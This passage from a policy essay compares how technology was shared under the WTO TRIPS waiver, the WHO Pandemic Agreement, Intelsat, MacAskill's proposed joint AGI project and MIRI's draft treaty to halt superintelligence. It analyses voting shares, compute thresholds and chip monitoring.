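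With help from scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand, Afrigen made its first tiny laboratory batches by February 2022, less than eight months after the announcement. To get a vaccine approved, the hub still needed larger equipment, consistent batches and human trials. WHO officials thought Moderna's help would have saved at least a year. When the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023, the vaccine had not entered human trials. The hub had begun training its partner manufacturers and was turning to other diseases, including tuberculosis.

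The hub was free to copy the vaccine but had no instruction in how to make it, which is roughly the position a patent waiver would have created. That was enough to make the vaccine in a laboratory but not to supply anyone during the pandemic. The case is an imperfect test of a waiver because by 2023 the world had more COVID-19 vaccine than it could use, so the hub had little reason to hurry.

Moderna could also change its pledge at any time. In March 2022 it limited the pledge to vaccines for 92 poorer countries, which did not include South Africa, where Moderna held patents. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech for patent infringement. Moderna had also offered to build its own factory in Kenya, but it put the project on hold in 2024 for lack of demand in Africa.

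### From a broad waiver to a narrow licence

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, has required members to protect patents, copyright and trade secrets since 1995. It already lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows someone else to use a patent without the owner's consent, provided they pay the owner adequately. The applicant must normally ask the owner for permission first, though not in an emergency, and must supply mainly the home market.

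The last condition is a problem for countries without drug factories, because they need imports. In 2003 WTO members created an export procedure for them. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, found that countries had used it once, when a Canadian company shipped an HIV drug to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. In May 2021 Bolivia tried to use it to buy 15 million doses of a copy of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from another Canadian company. More than a year later, Canada did not appear to have approved the application.

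India and South Africa argued that these procedures were not designed for a crisis on this scale. They also said that many developing countries lacked the laws needed to issue compulsory licences, and that exclusive deals between companies kept capable manufacturers out, according to Mercurio and Upreti's *From Necessity to Flexibility* (2022). They doubted that companies would share voluntarily. The WHO had set up a pool for sharing COVID-19 technology in May 2020, but manufacturers rejected it once they had vaccines, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025).

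Drug companies and most rich countries answered that the obstacles were supply bottlenecks, weak health systems and people's reluctance to be vaccinated, not patents. They also warned that a waiver would discourage research for the next pandemic. Companies could point to more than 300 partnerships to expand production, including AstraZeneca's with the Serum Institute of India. But the companies chose whom to teach, and by October 2021 high-income countries had given 133 doses for every 100 people, while low-income countries had given four.

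The companies were right that a patent waiver alone would not give anyone the know-how to make an mRNA vaccine. That was also a good reason to share the know-how, but most of them refused.

The original waiver proposal would not have forced companies to share their methods. On trade secrets, it would only have released governments from their duty to protect them. A government would still have needed a law to make a company disclose its methods, and Moderna kept its methods in the United States and Switzerland, beyond the reach of South African law. The US government was in the best position to compel Moderna, because its scientists had helped design the vaccine and it had paid for the main trial. It urged the company to do more for poorer countries but never ordered it to share its methods.

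### The American reversal

On 5 May 2021 Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, announced that the Biden administration would support a waiver for COVID-19 vaccines. China also dropped its opposition. Germany remained opposed, and the European Commission preferred to make compulsory licences easier to use. Mercurio and Upreti point out that the United States had agreed to negotiate but had not endorsed the broad proposal.

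The Biden administration could take this position without a vote in Congress, although some members introduced bills to give Congress more say or require its approval before the administration agreed to a waiver. The administration also risked relatively little, because the companies would keep their know-how and other governments would have to decide whether to use the waiver.

The United States, the European Union, India and South Africa then worked out a compromise. It was based mainly on the EU's counter-proposal, which relied on compulsory licensing, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision*. WTO members adopted a version of the compromise on 17 June 2022. The table compares the adopted version with the October 2020 proposal. The right-hand column follows the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022).

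| | What India and South Africa asked for | What the WTO granted |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Vaccines and what goes into making them |
| Rights | Patents, trade secrets, copyright and industrial designs | Patents, through compulsory licences |
| Countries | All WTO members | Developing countries |
| Exports | No limit | Any share of output, to other developing countries |
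| Payment to the owner | No duty under TRIPS | Adequate payment, which can reflect humanitarian aims |
| Duration | Until most of the world was immune | Five years, with a possible extension |

The WTO decision mainly changed the export rule. Knowledge Ecology International, an American campaign group, called it a "narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction" in *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022). The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, also found it insufficient in its statement *TRIPS Waiver* (2022), which noted that 65 states had co-sponsored the original request and that the talks had taken almost 20 months.

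The decision also encourages developing countries that can already make COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use the waiver. The Congressional Research Service says this was aimed largely at China, which made the promise. American critics still worried that China would steal the technology, but the United States had obtained a sharing rule that excluded its strongest competitor. The United States would find similar terms attractive in an AI treaty, but they would give China less reason to join.

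### A decision nobody seems to have used

A government that uses the WTO decision must notify the council that oversees TRIPS. The South Centre (2024) listed no such notification at the council's November 2024 meeting, and no government appears to have used it. The decision expires in June 2027 unless members extend it.

The delay had removed most of the decision's value. By July 2022, according to Mercurio and Upreti, there were few credible reports of shortages. Many developing countries were throwing away expired doses, and new factories were struggling to find customers. Even under optimistic assumptions, a developer starting then would have needed two or three years to bring a vaccine to market, according to a comment in IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022). The lack of use is therefore weak evidence of what a broader waiver could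 have done in October 2020.

WTO members were due to decide by December 2022 whether to extend the vaccine decision to tests and treatments, but they never agreed to do so. In January 2024 the chair was still circulating a draft report on the question, the WTO's *Paragraph 8 of the Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2024). Medicines Law & Policy argues that compulsory licensing suits treatments much better than vaccines. Many treatments are pills that a generic manufacturer can copy without help. The leading countries had therefore given way on patents for vaccines, where know-how protected their companies best, but not for treatments, where a patent licence would have been more useful.

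### How transfer became consensual

WHO members began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement in February 2022. A draft from early 2023 would have had governments support temporary waivers of intellectual property rights during a pandemic, and a draft that October would have committed them to agree on such waivers in the relevant institutions. The final text (WHO, 2025) only requires them to cooperate, "as appropriate", on temporary measures that they have already agreed to elsewhere.

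Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2024, when the draft WHO members sent to their assembly still had brackets around disputed passages. In the draft of 6 February 2025 (WHO, 2025), Article 11 was headed "Transfer of technology and know-how". The adopted heading keeps transfer of technology but replaces transfer of know-how with "cooperation on related know-how".

Article 11 was the last point in dispute. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that negotiators worked for more than 24 hours until the morning of 12 April 2025, broke off, and finished early on 16 April. The European Union, with Germany pressing hardest, wanted to define technology transfer as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". Developing countries refused because they feared the wording would make compulsory licences politically harder to use. The critical magazine Third World Resurgence blames the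 developed countries' demand for nearly wrecking the talks.

The compromise removed the word "voluntary" but kept most of its meaning. Each party must "promote and otherwise facilitate or incentivize" transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". The footnote also preserves states' rights under other agreements, so they can still issue compulsory licences. Under another paragraph, parties must respect such licences when they are consistent with TRIPS.

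Developing countries therefore kept their existing power over patents but gained no similar power over know-how. Medicines Law & Policy reports that they tried and failed to include a way to compel access to trade secrets across borders. During a pandemic, governments are only required to "encourage" manufacturers to share production information, and only "as appropriate".

The agreement may have more effect through public funding. The Global Observatory's *How the Landmark Pandemic Agreement Addresses Technology Transfer* (2025) notes that states could promote transfer by attaching conditions to research funding. Article 9 requires parties to have policies on including access terms in their research contracts, and these terms may cover licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A government that funds a vaccine can demand such terms before the company has developed the technology.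 But the agreement leaves the terms to each government, and the United States did not require Moderna to teach other manufacturers as a condition of its funding.

### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

Developing countries have more bargaining power over pathogens. Companies need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to design a vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The dispute led to a 2011 framework for influenza under which manufacturers sign contracts promising supplies to the WHO.

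Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement extends this exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would have to donate at least 10 per cent of its output and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to public health risk and need.

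That is much more than the poorest countries received early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but it would leave 80 per cent of output for other buyers. By September 2020, rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's people had reserved 51 per cent of the expected supply of the leading vaccines, and they could do so again under these rules.

*Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* describes the 20 per cent as a requirement on drug companies in participating countries. That goes further than the Agreement's text, which leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to an unfinished annex. The annex must also offer options for licences to manufacturers in developing countries and for other technology transfer, but the same footnote about consent applies to the latter.

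The seabed system also required companies to accept sharing terms by contract in return for something they needed, a mining site. The International Seabed Authority could refuse a site, but anyone can copy a genetic sequence once it is in an open database. If companies can download sequences anonymously, they can avoid the contracts. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries wanted to allow anonymous downloads, and developing countries feared they would hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines.

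At the July 2026 talks, the African states and the European Union each proposed a system with binding contracts. Buder (2026) compares the two proposals in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The African model would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they provide and would bind users early. The European model would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access.

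More than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that strict obligations from the start of research could slow it down, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. The warning is partly valid, since a system that companies avoid would supply no vaccines. But if companies signed contracts only after developing a product, developing countries would have lost most of their bargaining power.

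### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 states had voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions. But states cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts its annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. By November 2026, no state had signed or ratified it.

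The annex was due in May 2026, but that month the assembly gave negotiators another year. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional group that spoke in September demanded contracts with manufacturers. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegations described the September round as calm but had still not agreed which pathogens the system would cover.

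The next round ended on 13 November, again without a final text. Governments reaffirmed their commitment to finish the annex for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says the co-chairs reported significant progress, including on how to share benefits within a legally binding system. Three more rounds are due between January and March.

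### Whether consent to transfer won consent to the treaty

European governments accepted the agreement's text because of the wording of Article 11. Germany, whose company BioNTech developed one of the two main mRNA vaccines, had consistently resisted compulsory technology transfer but accepted the compromise. Neither Germany nor the EU has had to decide on ratification yet, and they may still refuse if the annex requires too much of their companies.

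On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. His stated reasons were the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its lack of political independence and the size of American contributions, not technology transfer. American negotiators were absent from the final bargaining over Article 11 three months later, The Express Tribune noted. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement.

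The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Such amendments bind every member that does not object in time, so the government had to object to stay out. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the refusal in July 2025, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The amendments do not require anyone to transfer technology, so a softer transfer clause could not have removed this objection. The Pandemic Agreement does state that the WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccination, but the Trump administration had already left the negotiations when members adopted it.

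Technology transfer would still have mattered under another president, since Biden's negotiators had also insisted that it be voluntary. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators wrote to Biden that the draft focused on mandated transfers of resources and technology and would shred intellectual property rights. They said that any such agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty. They had more than enough votes to block it there. The final wording dropped compulsory transfer, which answered part of their complaint, but they had also objected to giving the WHO more power. Developing countries gave up compulsory transfer and the United States still did not join, as had happened when the seabed transfer clause was deleted in 1994.

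The United States has since tried to get pathogen data on its own, which Gruber would call go-it-alone power. In late 2025 it began signing bilateral health agreements with African governments. Under a draft it circulated, these governments would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks in return for health aid, with no promised share of the resulting vaccines. Governments that accept such terms will have less to bargain with when they negotiate the annex.

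## Intelsat and the proposal for a jointly owned AI project

In 1964 the United States could have built a global satellite communications system alone. It was the only country that had launched a communications satellite, and an American company had just raised enough money from investors to build the system. Instead, the United States founded an organisation, soon known as Intelsat, in which 18 other countries were to own 39 per cent of the satellites and learn from the work they helped to pay for. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed building advanced AI in much the same way.

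### Why the United States wanted partners

Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States still led in communications satellites. A month later, President John F. Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech as his plan for a moon landing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, one of the US government's main aims for the system was to win over developing countries.

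A purely commercial system would probably not have reached those countries. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States, and most traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve anyone else. In 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own satellites. They would have circled at medium altitude, so AT&T would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

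In August 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone companies and the general public each received half the shares, and the president appointed three of the 15 directors. The law told Comsat to build the system with other countries, although the government had not yet consulted any of them. Grosselin argues in Space Force Journal that successive administrations put cooperation, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term profit.

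The United States also had practical reasons to cooperate. A telephone call needs a station at each end, so foreign governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. An international conference in which each state had one vote decided which radio frequencies satellites could use. The need for foreign money was a much weaker reason, because Comsat's share sale raised $200 million, the amount negotiators expected the system to cost, and investors would have bought more.

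American officials also knew that their advantage would fade. A February 1964 position paper, in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. It predicted that Europeans would let Comsat manage the early system only if they received assurances about the permanent one. Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint describes a leader reasoning this way. European governments briefly considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc, although Comsat wanted to deal with them one at a time.

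### How the votes worked

Each country named a telephone authority or company to invest in Intelsat. Each investor held ownership and votes in proportion to its share of the costs. Negotiators set the shares by expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which contains the treaty text, gives Comsat, the American investor, 61 of 100 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The estimates included long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Comsat also managed the system.

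Comsat could pass ordinary decisions alone, and the other members could not outvote it on anything. On 14 important matters, including the budget and large contracts, it needed at least 12.5 votes besides its own. The European countries together had 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so if all the Europeans objected, Comsat would be four votes short even with the other three countries' support.

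But the Europeans could not block decisions about the first global system indefinitely. If 60 days passed without a decision on its satellites, or on a related budget, contract or launch, Comsat needed only 8.5 votes besides its own, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. The United States had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement limited countries outside the original list to 17 votes in total. Comsat started with 61 votes, so it could never fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6. Hadshar and MacAskill give its starting share as 60.1 per cent, but with that share it could have fallen to 49.9 per cent and lost its majority.

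The 1964 agreement did not need the Senate's consent. It bound governments as soon as they signed, unless they reserved the right to approve the text later. Ten governments, including those of France and Italy, submitted their approval after signing. The United States joined by executive agreement, relying on the 1962 law, which the Senate had passed by 66 votes to 11 after ending a filibuster by opponents of private ownership. The United States seems to have joined the permanent agreement of 1971 in the same way. Congress could pass a similar law for a joint AI project, though senators might still demand that the agreement go to the Senate as a treaty, as Republicans did with the Pandemic Agreement.

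### What members learned and what Washington kept

Intelsat's contracts required companies that designed or built its equipment to disclose any inventions and technical data that came directly from the work. Every member, and any company in a member's territory, could use these without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites.

Contractors kept more control over technology they already owned. If they built it into Intelsat's equipment, the governing committee only had to try to obtain a right for members to use it on fair and reasonable terms, and only where members needed that technology to use the new inventions. The disclosure rule also exempted contracts that Comsat had signed before the agreement, including the one for the first satellite, Early Bird.

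Companies could easily accept this mandatory transfer because Intelsat had paid for the new work and nobody could use the results to build a competing system. By contrast, the seabed clause that Reagan later refused would have covered equipment and know-how that companies had developed with their own money.

Members got less practical experience than they had hoped. They could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but Intelsat awarded contracts to the best offer. It had to spread the work among members, roughly in proportion to their shares, only when offers matched on quality, price and delivery. American companies usually won, and in the early years 92 per cent of Intelsat's spending went to the United States. European companies could read the results but did not learn to build the satellites themselves. Vaccine manufacturers that had access to a patent but no training faced a similar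 problem.

The disclosure rule left out rockets, whose technology also served ballistic missiles. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved a separate policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. Bundy (1965) informed government departments of the policy in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*. Departments could refuse to provide technology critical to a satellite programme if the recipient would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system.

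*National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) contains the fullest version of the policy. It let departments withhold complete satellites and rockets, detailed drawings, production methods and launches. Departments enforced the policy through export licences and did not have to accept a buyer's account of its plans. The policy did not restrict ground stations, general scientific publications or the information that Intelsat's contracts entitled members to receive.

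The United States shared what countries needed to use Intelsat much more generously than what they needed to compete with it. In March 1966, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 342* (1966) promoted early satellite service for less-developed countries. But when the United States offered to help a European rocket organisation that year, it made the offer subject to the satellite policy, according to Rostow's *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (1966).

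France and West Germany built an experimental satellite, Symphonie, but needed an American rocket to launch it. Under the policy, the United States launched it in 1974 on condition that they did not use it commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later took much of the commercial launch market from American companies.

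### Renegotiation, the Soviet Union and privatisation

The 1964 agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements. Talks began in February 1969 and produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971). It took effect in February 1973 and limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat gave up management over the following six years.

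The new Board of Governors could take a major decision with two thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of their shares. The United States had one governor, so it no longer had a guaranteed veto. It had also wanted to keep the ban on regional satellite systems, but the new agreement included a procedure for approving them.

The Soviet Union took no part in this. The United States had been inviting it to talks since early 1963, and it accepted in February 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, suggested waiting until June, when talks with the Europeans would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". In Geneva that month, Soviet delegates objected to American control based on telephone traffic and to terms that they thought discriminated against countries joining later. The Americans replied that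 the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

The Soviet Union launched its own communications satellite in April 1965, less than three weeks after Early Bird. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, so it had little need for Intelsat and could expect few votes there. In 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

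By the 1990s Intelsat faced competition from regional satellites and optical cables. It had to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination forced it to do the same in poor ones. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to subsidise goodwill. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the American market unless it privatised, and Intelsat became a private company the next year.

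### Whether sharing served the leader

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the United States did better through Intelsat than it would have done alone. Imposing a system on other countries would have undermined its effort to win their goodwill. Working with partners, it achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Many developing countries joined, and American media spread widely.

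The first part of this argument is the strongest, because the US government wanted a system that other countries would willingly use. Intelsat's near-monopoly is weaker evidence for sharing, because it came partly from the policy of denying rivals technology and launches, which the United States could have followed without partners. It is also hard to say how much of America's cultural influence came from shared satellites rather than from its films and television programmes.

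The authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that it differs from satellites in important ways: AGI would have much greater military value, and governments have been less involved in developing it. They think American dependence on allies for chip production favours a joint project, because it gives the United States more to gain from an agreement. They do not claim that such a project is the best way to govern AI.

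Military and civilian uses were also easier to separate with satellites than they would be with a general AI model. In 1964 the US Defense Department wanted to share Comsat's system, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join if half of it was reserved for American military use. The armed forces could build their own satellites and leave Intelsat to its civilian customers.

### MacAskill's design for an AI project

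MacAskill developed the comparison into a plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He warns that many of its details are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip production. The founding members would divide the project's shares as follows.

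| Who holds the shares | Percentage | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear for those that do not join |
| Later buyers, both countries and companies | 23 | Countries only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and finance training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need permission for a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations (FLOP). Inspectors would have to verify that the resulting model could not automate much of AI research.

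Countries that stayed out would also have a reason to observe the limit. Those that did so and did not attack members would count as in good standing, and could use the project's models over the internet, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. The project would shut other countries out of AI-related trade. In Barrett's terms, the plan lowers N, the value of staying outside, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did.

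Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder one part. Two thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. These rules are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds and to protect the models from thieves.

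#### A vote on releasing a model

Suppose the United States wants to publish the weights of a new model. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agree, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany object. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, each has 1.875 votes, so the supporters have

52 + 4 × 1.875 = 59.5.

Publishing weights is a major decision and needs two thirds of all votes, or about 66.7. The United States could look for the missing 7.2 votes among the other 33. But MacAskill's main text also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, and only five are in favour. The four objectors could therefore block publication with 7.5 votes between them.

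The draft treaty in his appendix leaves out the rule about founders, so under that version the objectors would lose once the United States won the extra votes it needed. It might not need any, because companies would have no votes and countries outside the project might have none either. If more than 22 of the 100 shares carried no votes and did not count towards the total, the United States alone would have over two thirds of the votes.

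Under either version, the partners could not block an ordinary decision, because the United States would have a majority. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing a developer, deploying a model and setting limits on the values it is trained to follow. It does not include the size or date of the next training run. The partners could therefore block the public release of a finished model, but not an American plan to build a stronger one. To stop it, they would have to threaten to shut down the data centres, a drastic step against a country they also depended on for their defence.

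The United States would have the opposite protection. Its 52 votes would be enough to block anything the others wanted.

### Why the United States might join

MacAskill mainly argues that the plan would give the United States control of an AGI monopoly. Partners would share the cost, supply researchers and promise chips and chip-making equipment, perhaps agreeing not to supply rivals. Talented Americans who distrusted a purely national project might also be more willing to work for a joint one.

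He adds that partners could threaten to withhold equipment, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or start a joint project of their own. He concedes that many of these steps look unlikely today. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because a country left behind could lose all its power. But he thinks American leaders probably will not expect one.

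Like the 1964 agreement, the plan leaves the permanent terms for later. Members would negotiate them within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s the promise of new terms was credible because other countries were catching up. If AGI gave the United States a growing lead, it would have little reason to accept a smaller share later. The other founders would therefore need strong guarantees from the start, but at that stage the United States might prefer to proceed alone.

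### Leaks, China and money

The first objection is that a project with nine founders would give spies more officials, buildings and contractors to target than an American one would. MacAskill lists this among the disadvantages. Supporters reply that the project could admit few countries, require strict security from all of them and withhold the complete weights. Members with a stake in the project would also have less reason to build or publish a competing model.

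This is a good answer to the worry about handing technology to partners, but it offers them a different bargain from Intelsat's. Intelsat gave every member the inventions and data from its contracts, whereas MacAskill's partners would receive profits, votes and pieces of encrypted weights that are useless on their own. The encryption scheme also needs to protect the weights while a model is running, because the computer then uses all of them and the host country could try to copy them.

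China is a harder case. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it, but he would encourage it to join later. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join. China would receive a share even without joining, provided it was in good standing. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be split equally among countries and half by population, so China would get about 0.9 per cent of the equity if every country qualified. It could buy more, but it would have to stop training frontier models in return for a minority stake in a project that the United States controlled.

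The Soviet Union objected to a similar imbalance in Geneva and did not join Intelsat. Its absence did little harm because a separate satellite network could not endanger anyone. But a separate Chinese AGI project would defeat much of the purpose of a monopoly, which is to give the developer time to slow down. MacAskill relies on chip restrictions and exclusion from AI trade to deter countries from staying out. Those measures might slow China, but it would probably see them as an attempt to keep it behind permanently. The plan is therefore better suited to binding American allies than to limiting China.

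The third objection is that the United States does not need its allies' money. It did not need their money in 1964 either, since Comsat had raised enough at home, but it did need their ground stations. American AI companies, by contrast, can already sell to foreign customers over the internet. Allied money could matter more if MacAskill is right that the largest training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, a sum that even the US government might struggle to approve.

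The partners' strongest bargaining tool is probably chip-making equipment, particularly Dutch machines. The United States can already buy chips made with these machines, so the Netherlands would have to risk a profitable trade to gain a vote. Taiwan has similar power over chip production but would not be a founder. These countries might take that risk if they thought AGI was close, but then the United States would also have more reason to find alternative suppliers.

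American AI companies could also object. Congress created Comsat before AT&T had a satellite business to lose, and telephone companies received half the shares. MacAskill would let large companies buy shares in the project, but those that did not win its contracts would lose the right to train their best models independently.

### Selling shares instead

Under an alternative called open global investment, companies would keep developing AGI but would invite shareholders from around the world, including rival states. There could be one company or several. The host government would still regulate them, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell. In one version, no country could own more than perhaps 20 per cent, and the shares with the most votes would go only to citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI. Some data centres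 would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promises.

| | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's project | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American control | 61 per cent of votes | 52 per cent of votes | Regulation, plus any American shareholdings |
| Technology for partners | Data and inventions from new contracts, but not rockets | Use of models and parts of encrypted weights | Whatever the companies sell |
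| Limits on rivals | No American technology or launches for competing systems | Training limit, with trade exclusion for those who break it | None in the basic version |
| Legal basis | Executive agreement | New treaty | Existing company law, with optional agreements |

Supporters argue that share ownership is more inclusive than it looks, and compare it with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they held equal stakes and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure open investment is slightly more equal, but people in poor countries would still own almost nothing unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

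Open investment is much easier for the United States to accept than MacAskill's project. Foreigners can already buy shares in several of the largest American technology companies, and the basic version of open investment needs no treaty, Senate vote or transfer of know-how. The hardest part is the promise not to nationalise, because a future Congress could repeal it when AI became valuable enough to seize.

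The plan also gives other governments much less. Shareholders would receive dividends and could vote on company policy, but the United States could still restrict exports of the best models. China could buy shares and continue its own programme, perhaps slightly less urgently. Follower states that also wanted limits on training or access to technology would have to negotiate a separate agreement, which the United States would have no more reason to sign than before.

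## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and what its members would share

MacAskill's plan would let the United States and its partners build advanced AI first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that nobody build it until it is safe. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with anything like today's methods.

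The institute's draft treaty, published in November 2025 with a commentary on its articles, would stop the training of more capable general models, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. It would require a great deal of restraint from the leading country but very little sharing.

### What members would stop doing

The limits depend on how many calculations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Members would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could receive further training only up to 10²³ FLOP.

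The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so under the ban no member could lawfully train another model on that scale. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the limit low to leave a margin for error, and they allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

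A limit on computing power alone would weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer calculations. The paper uses an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²², in three years.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general models, ways of spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach any research that the treaty's technical body prohibited. The authors think enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom officials could interview.

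### Finding the chips

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility declared to the technical body. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep ownership of the chips and could run existing AI models on them, while inspectors, cameras and power meters monitored for any training of new models.

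The threshold of 16 comes from the time that a hidden cluster would need. The training time in seconds is

t = F ÷ (n × r × u),

where F is the number of calculations, n is the number of chips, r is the speed of each chip and u is the fraction of that speed that the developer achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second. If u is one half, 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 chips gets there in under three hours.

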